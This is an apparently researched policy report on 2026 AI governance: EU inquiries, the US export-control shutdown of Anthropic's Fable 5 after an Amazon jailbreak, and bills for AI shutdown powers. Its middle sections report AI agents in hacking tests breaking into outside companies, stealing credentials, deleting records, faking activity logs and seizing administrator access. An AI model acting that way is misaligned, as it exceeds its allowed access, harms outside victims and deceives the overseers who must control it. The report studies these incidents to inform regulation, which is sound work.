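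According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission contacted both companies in October about the incidents. It followed up on 6 November by asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

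A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore have nothing to report for weeks. Penalising late reports would not help much. The AI Office would instead have to show that the monitoring was inadequate, which is presumably why it asked about monitoring in its August requests.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The people who described the plan thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

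By then the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or announced that a model would be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

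## Spring and June 2026: Washington tests models before release and takes two offline

The US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline seven weeks before the European Commission gained the power to have a model withdrawn. The US had no law written for this purpose. The Trump administration had spent its first year removing federal rules on AI and opposing state ones. Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed the administration's approach.

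### How Mythos changed the administration's policy

Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so they could fix their products before attackers found the same flaws.

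Officials wanted to use Mythos to check federal networks, and they worried about what a similar model could do to banks in the wrong hands. On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). Anthropic was in court against the government at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk".

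Mythos sped up work on AI security that the administration had already begun, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

### The agreements with CAISI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. As in 2024, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

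A company still chooses whether to sign, CAISI still cannot delay a release, and NIST calls the changes that result from the tests "voluntary product improvements".

### The June executive order

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May but cancelled at the last minute, saying he worried it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. An early draft would have made government review compulsory, and a later one allowed 90 days for it. The order he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days.

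The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the order, number 14409. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use them to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a framework under which a developer could:

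- ask whether a model it was developing qualified;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The order has no compute threshold, so it could cover a small model that is very good at hacking. But a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model qualifies, because the tests are secret. The order also does not cover models that are dangerous only in other ways, such as by helping people make biological weapons.

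Developers could ignore all of this without penalty. The section on frontier models expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. However, the order left agencies' existing powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Some critics objected even to the voluntary version. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use a role in choosing early customers against companies in conflict with the administration.

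### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that the government had explicitly approved its release.

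Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of the safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent.

The next day officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning that the government considered Fable a national security threat. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a government licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States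 and those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Blocking customers by country would have missed foreigners living in the US, such as a French engineer in Boston, and customers do not have to prove their nationality to open an account. So by 10 pm the company had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Its other models stayed online.

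### Negotiation and return

Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke to Anthropic's negotiators on Saturday 13 June, according to Quartz (2026). The company's technical staff reached Washington on Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. Press reports said officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction. Lutnick addressed his later letters to another co-founder, Tom Brown.

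The Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that exempted Anthropic from needing a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

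Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or "should circumstances change".

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, an automated filter, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for their research. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the government on which other organisations, in the US and abroad,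 could have Mythos 5.

### Two accounts of the danger

According to the government, a trusted partner had shown that the safeguards could fail, and Anthropic would not act. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI "czar", said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the government imposed export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The legal reason given in Lutnick's letter was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

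In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the customer, a telecoms firm, without needing to be threatened.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws.

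Those tests are evidence against the claim that the results in Amazon's report were themselves dangerous. They can't show whether someone using the same method with more effort could have reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic says the method exposed none of those abilities. It also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point, though most of it comes from the company. More than 120 outside security and technology professionals backed Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The government has not published the assessment behind its decision. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it did not report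 the basis for that suspicion.

Officials could have spent hours on the phone with Amodei and still given him only 90 minutes once they decided to issue a formal demand, so both timings could be accurate.

### The case for acting first

Anthropic itself had said that a model like Mythos was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Only those safeguards separated the public product from the restricted one, so a credible report that they had failed deserved an urgent response. A government can reverse a shutdown after a few days, but not an attack on a hospital or a bank. Officials also had no milder power designed for the situation, such as a right to suspend one feature while they examined the evidence.

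An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. This is a reasonable ground for treating Anthropic differently only if the jailbreak gave access to those greater abilities, and Anthropic denies that it did.

The argument from caution also leaves out how the shutdown harmed people who use such models for defence. The open letter's signatories pointed out that defenders lost their best tools while rival Chinese models, which anyone could download, were only months behind. If attackers could get the same help from another model, taking Fable offline gave potential victims little protection.

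### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the licence requirements in detailed regulations, which a company can normally read to find out whether its product needs a licence.

In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comments that usually precede a new rule. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Ignoring one carries the same penalties as breaking a published rule.

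The deemed-export rule extended the letter to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rule.

All of this assumes the company is exporting something. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the summary is sent to Canada. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control.

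**The weights** fit export law best because they are the technology itself, and the Biden administration had briefly put weights on the control list. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and would not stop the lawyer, who never receives them. It might also keep away the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

**Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such software might count as technology, but a summary of a contract would not. This theory therefore justifies blocking everyone only if the safeguards cannot reliably distinguish between the two kinds of answer.

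The reading that **access itself** is the export matches what Lutnick ordered, but it has the least support in past practice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS did not already have it.

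The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get the item. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support for that risk. But the second provision concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and the firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

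The procedure is also open to challenge. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had held the consultation and given the public notice that the Act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed Commerce's letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the letter rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

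Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the letter's legal basis "very shaky". He also raised the First Amendment, because US courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, sued after its Canadian staff lost access to Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls within days, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The question of remote use could then stay open until the government sends another letter.

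### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein is less dismissive of the legal basis than Bullock and calls it plausible. His main objection is that officials have no standard for when to use the power. In his first letter, Lutnick did not say how dangerous a model must be, what evidence is enough, or what Anthropic had to fix to get its models back. Without that information, a company cannot know whether it is complying, and a court has little basis for judging the decision. Security decisions also become hard to tell from political ones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the letter to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, while Sacks denied any connection.

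Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Several bills from later in 2026 would do so. Anthropic agrees with the principle. Days before the letter, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

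The standard was still missing after the controls were lifted. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter of 30 June sets no criteria for reimposing them and grants no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic has proposed part of a standard and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. The scheme would give officials and companies a common vocabulary, but it does not set a score that should justify a shutdown, and it is being written by the companies it would apply to.

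R Street argued that the letter created the compulsory approval that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier. This is not quite right legally, because the order only declined to create such a system and did not forbid the use of export powers, but it seems to describe the effect on developers accurately. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Asked in July what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

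The voluntary framework might have made the process more predictable. In early August an official said it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, since they could show attackers what to look for, but those reasons do not obviously apply to the procedure, such as who decides and how a company can object.

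### The reaction in Europe

European politicians mostly discussed dependence on the United States rather than the jailbreak. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to order a shutdown a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European models and data centres.

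The European Commission had already proposed measures earlier in June to strengthen the EU's own chips, cloud services and AI, and the episode gave the plan's supporters a concrete example. European models would protect users from an American order only if they were good enough to replace Fable and did not depend on American chips or cloud companies, which the US could also restrict.

The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 and companies had been testing it when it went offline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The UK had early access to the safeguards through AISI, which helped test them before release, but this gave it no say in whether British users could keep the model.

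## July to September 2026: models break out of tests, and existing law is put to the question

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, the developer gives a model a target inside a closed-off environment, called a sandbox, usually with the model's normal safeguards switched off. The models were all pursuing the tasks their testers had set, and nobody is known to have been injured.

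### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Four days later, OpenAI realised that the agents behind the break-in were probably its own.

According to OpenAI (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research prototype that the company never intended to release. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and went looking for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live server processes, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

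Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, but saw no effect on other customers' models or data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. It took that system offline, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests two days later. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI first contacted it as a worried customer, asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

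Stopping the prototype also took time. OpenAI reported shutting down the work that used this family of models by 23 July and ended all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. The prototype should have been easy to stop, since it ran on the company's own servers and only a few employees used it.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins on 30 July, and a wider search in August turned up a fourth:

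- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database of live data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
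- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July and began notifying the first three victims on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or using credentials it found online. The testing firm Irregular, which had also run the Anthropic tests, told Google about the intrusions in late July. Google informed the companies and the federal authorities but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google's reason, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked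 three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), was that the model had done no damage and had stopped when it noticed the mistake.

The UK government's AISI also had trouble during a test. It reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

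### The OpenAI incident under five sets of rules

The table shows how the law as it stood in July 2026 applies to the Hugging Face break-in. California section numbers refer to the state's Business and Professions Code.

| | Was OpenAI covered? | Was it a reportable incident? | Whom to tell, and by when | Was an outside test required? | Could an authority order a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
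| California | Yes: SB 53, section 22757.11 | No, according to the state, which applied the definition in section 22757.11 | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if reportable: section 22757.13 | No: section 22757.12 only requires disclosure of outsiders' role | Not under SB 53; a judge could grant an injunction under section 17203 |
| New York | Not yet: the RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 | No duty yet | No duty yet; later, 72 hours | No, and the act will not require one | No |
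| Illinois | Almost certainly not yet: the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July | No duty yet | No duty yet; later, usually 15 days | Not yet; later, an outside audit | No |
| EU | Yes, as a developer: Articles 51 and 55 | Disputed: Article 2(8) exempts testing before release | AI Office "without undue delay" under Article 55; five days for a serious cyber breach under Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice | Not by Article 55; the Code requires one before some releases, in Appendix 3 | Not until 2 August, when Article 93 took effect, and then only for models on the EU market |
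| UK | No: no statute covers frontier developers as such | No duty under AI law | Nobody under AI law | No: AISI tests by agreement | No power designed for AI |

The Illinois date is almost certain because a bill the state's legislature passes in spring normally takes effect the following January unless it sets another date.

California came closest to having an applicable law, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

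SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. This describes the agents' actions well, but the harm must also reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and the harm at Hugging Face was far below it.

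The fourth kind of incident, which counts even if no one is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, but ExploitGym measures hacking, so the state could have argued that the incident was reportable. It would also have had to show the greater risk and prove that the models exceeded the law's compute threshold.

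A report would have added little in this case. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July and had told the public by 21 July, well before the 15-day reporting deadline of 4 August. A clear duty to report would have mattered more for the warnings in May and June, or for Google's break-ins, which stayed private for almost two months after Google learned of them.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text partly supports him. It counted an event as a safety incident, even without an actual injury, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because, for example, a model acted on its own or important controls failed. The shutdown and audit duties would also have applied if the prototype exceeded the bill's thresholds. It is less clear whether an annual audit would have found the weakness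 in time.

The federal government had the export powers it had used against Anthropic in June, but they were poorly suited to this case. A similar letter could have barred foreign employees from accessing the prototype, but Americans at OpenAI could have continued to test it.

### Rules that begin at release

Much of the law takes effect when a developer offers a model to outsiders. In California the developer must then publish a report on the model, and under the EU's Code of Practice it must send one to the AI Office beforehand. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so neither requirement would have applied. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, nonetheless describes the model as one that OpenAI "released".

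SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The developer must also send its risk assessments to the state. But the law sets no standard for isolating a dangerous test from the internet.

Rules that require more testing could make this problem worse. A thorough hacking test needs a capable model with few safeguards, so each test creates another chance of escape unless the law also specifies how to contain the model. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has since asked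 the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems.

It makes sense to treat tests differently, because red teams try to make models misbehave, and an agency that received a report every time they succeeded would soon stop reading them. But the exemption only needs to cover what happens inside the test. If a model enters an outsider's computer, it makes little difference to the owner that the model was being tested. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, still limited its reporting duty to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out.

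AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency laws as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against specifying a sandbox's design in statute, but a weak one against a duty to report unauthorised access to someone else's systems, since that duty would not depend on how the test worked.

### Does the EU exemption apply?

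Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Read literally, both cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6, the other model involved, because OpenAI had given it to selected partners on 26 June, before the July tests. If those partners included customers in the EU, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the tests came before the model went on the market, although the test version had fewer safeguards than the commercial one.

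Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it would be a stretch to apply it to OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a laboratory test into the real world.

The Commission holds that a developer's duties apply throughout a model's life. Under its 2025 guidelines, that life begins when the main training run starts, and later versions the developer makes from the same run count as the same model. The Act offers some support for this view, since Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can arise months before release. These provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply before the sale.

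The Commission's reading is most persuasive for models that eventually reach customers. To apply that reading to the prototype, the Commission might try to show that the prototype came from the same training run as one of OpenAI's commercial models. It could also argue that OpenAI's risk assessment for GPT-5.6 should have covered the July tests. That argument would not depend on the prototype's status.

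Another unreleased model, whose agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, may be easier to connect to a product. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as its next product, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If the two shared a main training run, the guidelines would treat them as one model. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the matter if the Commission opens the proceedings it was planning in December.

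Even under a broad reading of the duties, the Commission would have limited power to stop the prototype. Article 93 lets it restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw the model, but nobody was offering the prototype there. The Commission could more plausibly require OpenAI to change how it assesses risk, or fine the company for failing to do so.

### Was ordinary law enough?

Some people objected to treating the incidents as a new kind of danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised the use of "rogue" and "loss of human control" to describe systems carrying out a task they had been given, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. On this view, the companies ran their tests badly, and existing law on hacking and computer security already covers that.

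The facts partly support this. Mistakes left internet connections open in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But in OpenAI's case, the agents broke through the isolation themselves.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, because the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access. It withdrew that explanation in September after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Isolating the tests from the internet would still have protected the victims, but a developer that relies on isolation alone has little protection if someone leaves a connection open by mistake.

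Computer-crime law is hard to apply to accidents. The main hacking offences in the US and UK generally apply only when a person intentionally accesses a computer without permission. A model is not a person, and there is no public evidence that anyone at these companies wanted the break-ins. Some offences also cover recklessness, and a prosecutor might cite the warnings OpenAI received in May and June, but a conviction would be difficult.

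Data-breach laws have a different weakness. They generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but Anthropic's victims did not know that anyone had taken their data, and only Anthropic had the records that could reveal the break-in.

Civil law is more flexible, and California has used it. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance (roughly, conduct that endangers a whole community), neither under SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported only 27. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has ruled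 on the allegations. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

The lawsuit shows that a state can act without an AI-specific law, though it came four months after the attack. The fines may also be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. An order to give up profits could cost OpenAI far more, and an injunction could change how it runs tests.

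The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company's systems allegedly detected the agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A judge could order OpenAI to make such runs stop automatically, which the rules in force in July did not specifically require.

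## July to December 2026: the shutdown and testing bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government order a company to stop a frontier model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. More bills followed in September, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

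### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill before Congress would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would enforce it through CISA, the agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure.

The bill would apply to companies that run a sufficiently expensive AI system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through an interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

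A system meets the bill's cost threshold if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Training the hypothetical model from the discussion of compute thresholds, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would take about 20 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $51 million, so the bill would not cover the model. At that price, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, between the EU's and California's. It would rise as computing got cheaper, because $100 million would buy more operations.

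The revenue test is badly worded. A model released in January earned nothing the year before, so the law, read literally, might not cover the newest models for months. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's systems above the cost threshold. The Secretary could clarify this, because the bill requires new rules on both definitions within 90 days of becoming law and every year after.

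### What companies would have to build

Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to require these companies to maintain a shutdown capability. They would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, shut down the whole system, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The company or the Secretary could identify an account as risky because it might cause a serious incident, break the law or merely breach the company's terms of service.

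When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a graded set of responses to a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, limit its users or computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or shut it down. It might also move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. For example, if criminals were using a model to break into hospital computer systems, the company could stop the model from running code but let it keep answering questions.

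The bill only requires the Secretary to consider this ladder, along with the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The accompanying press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), goes further and describes the ladder as something the act would establish. The Secretary must also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, due three months after the binding rules. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, but the rules could.

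### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
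- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires actual harm, so the Secretary could sometimes issue an order before anyone was hurt, but not merely because an incident seemed likely.

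The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity data, tell users how the order affects them where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, if necessary by inspecting the company's premises.

A company would have 48 hours after receiving the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider it, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

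The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Rozenshtein criticised a similar omission in Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

A company that broke the general rules could pay up to $2 million for each day of the violation, and one that disobeyed an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million of annual revenue could lose a year's revenue in 25 days. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company fixed them within 30 days of discovery.

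### Would the bill have covered the OpenAI incident?

Lieu's press release cites the Hugging Face break-in as one of two recent incidents that raised problems the bill addresses. But the draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and the bill's definitions fit the incident poorly.

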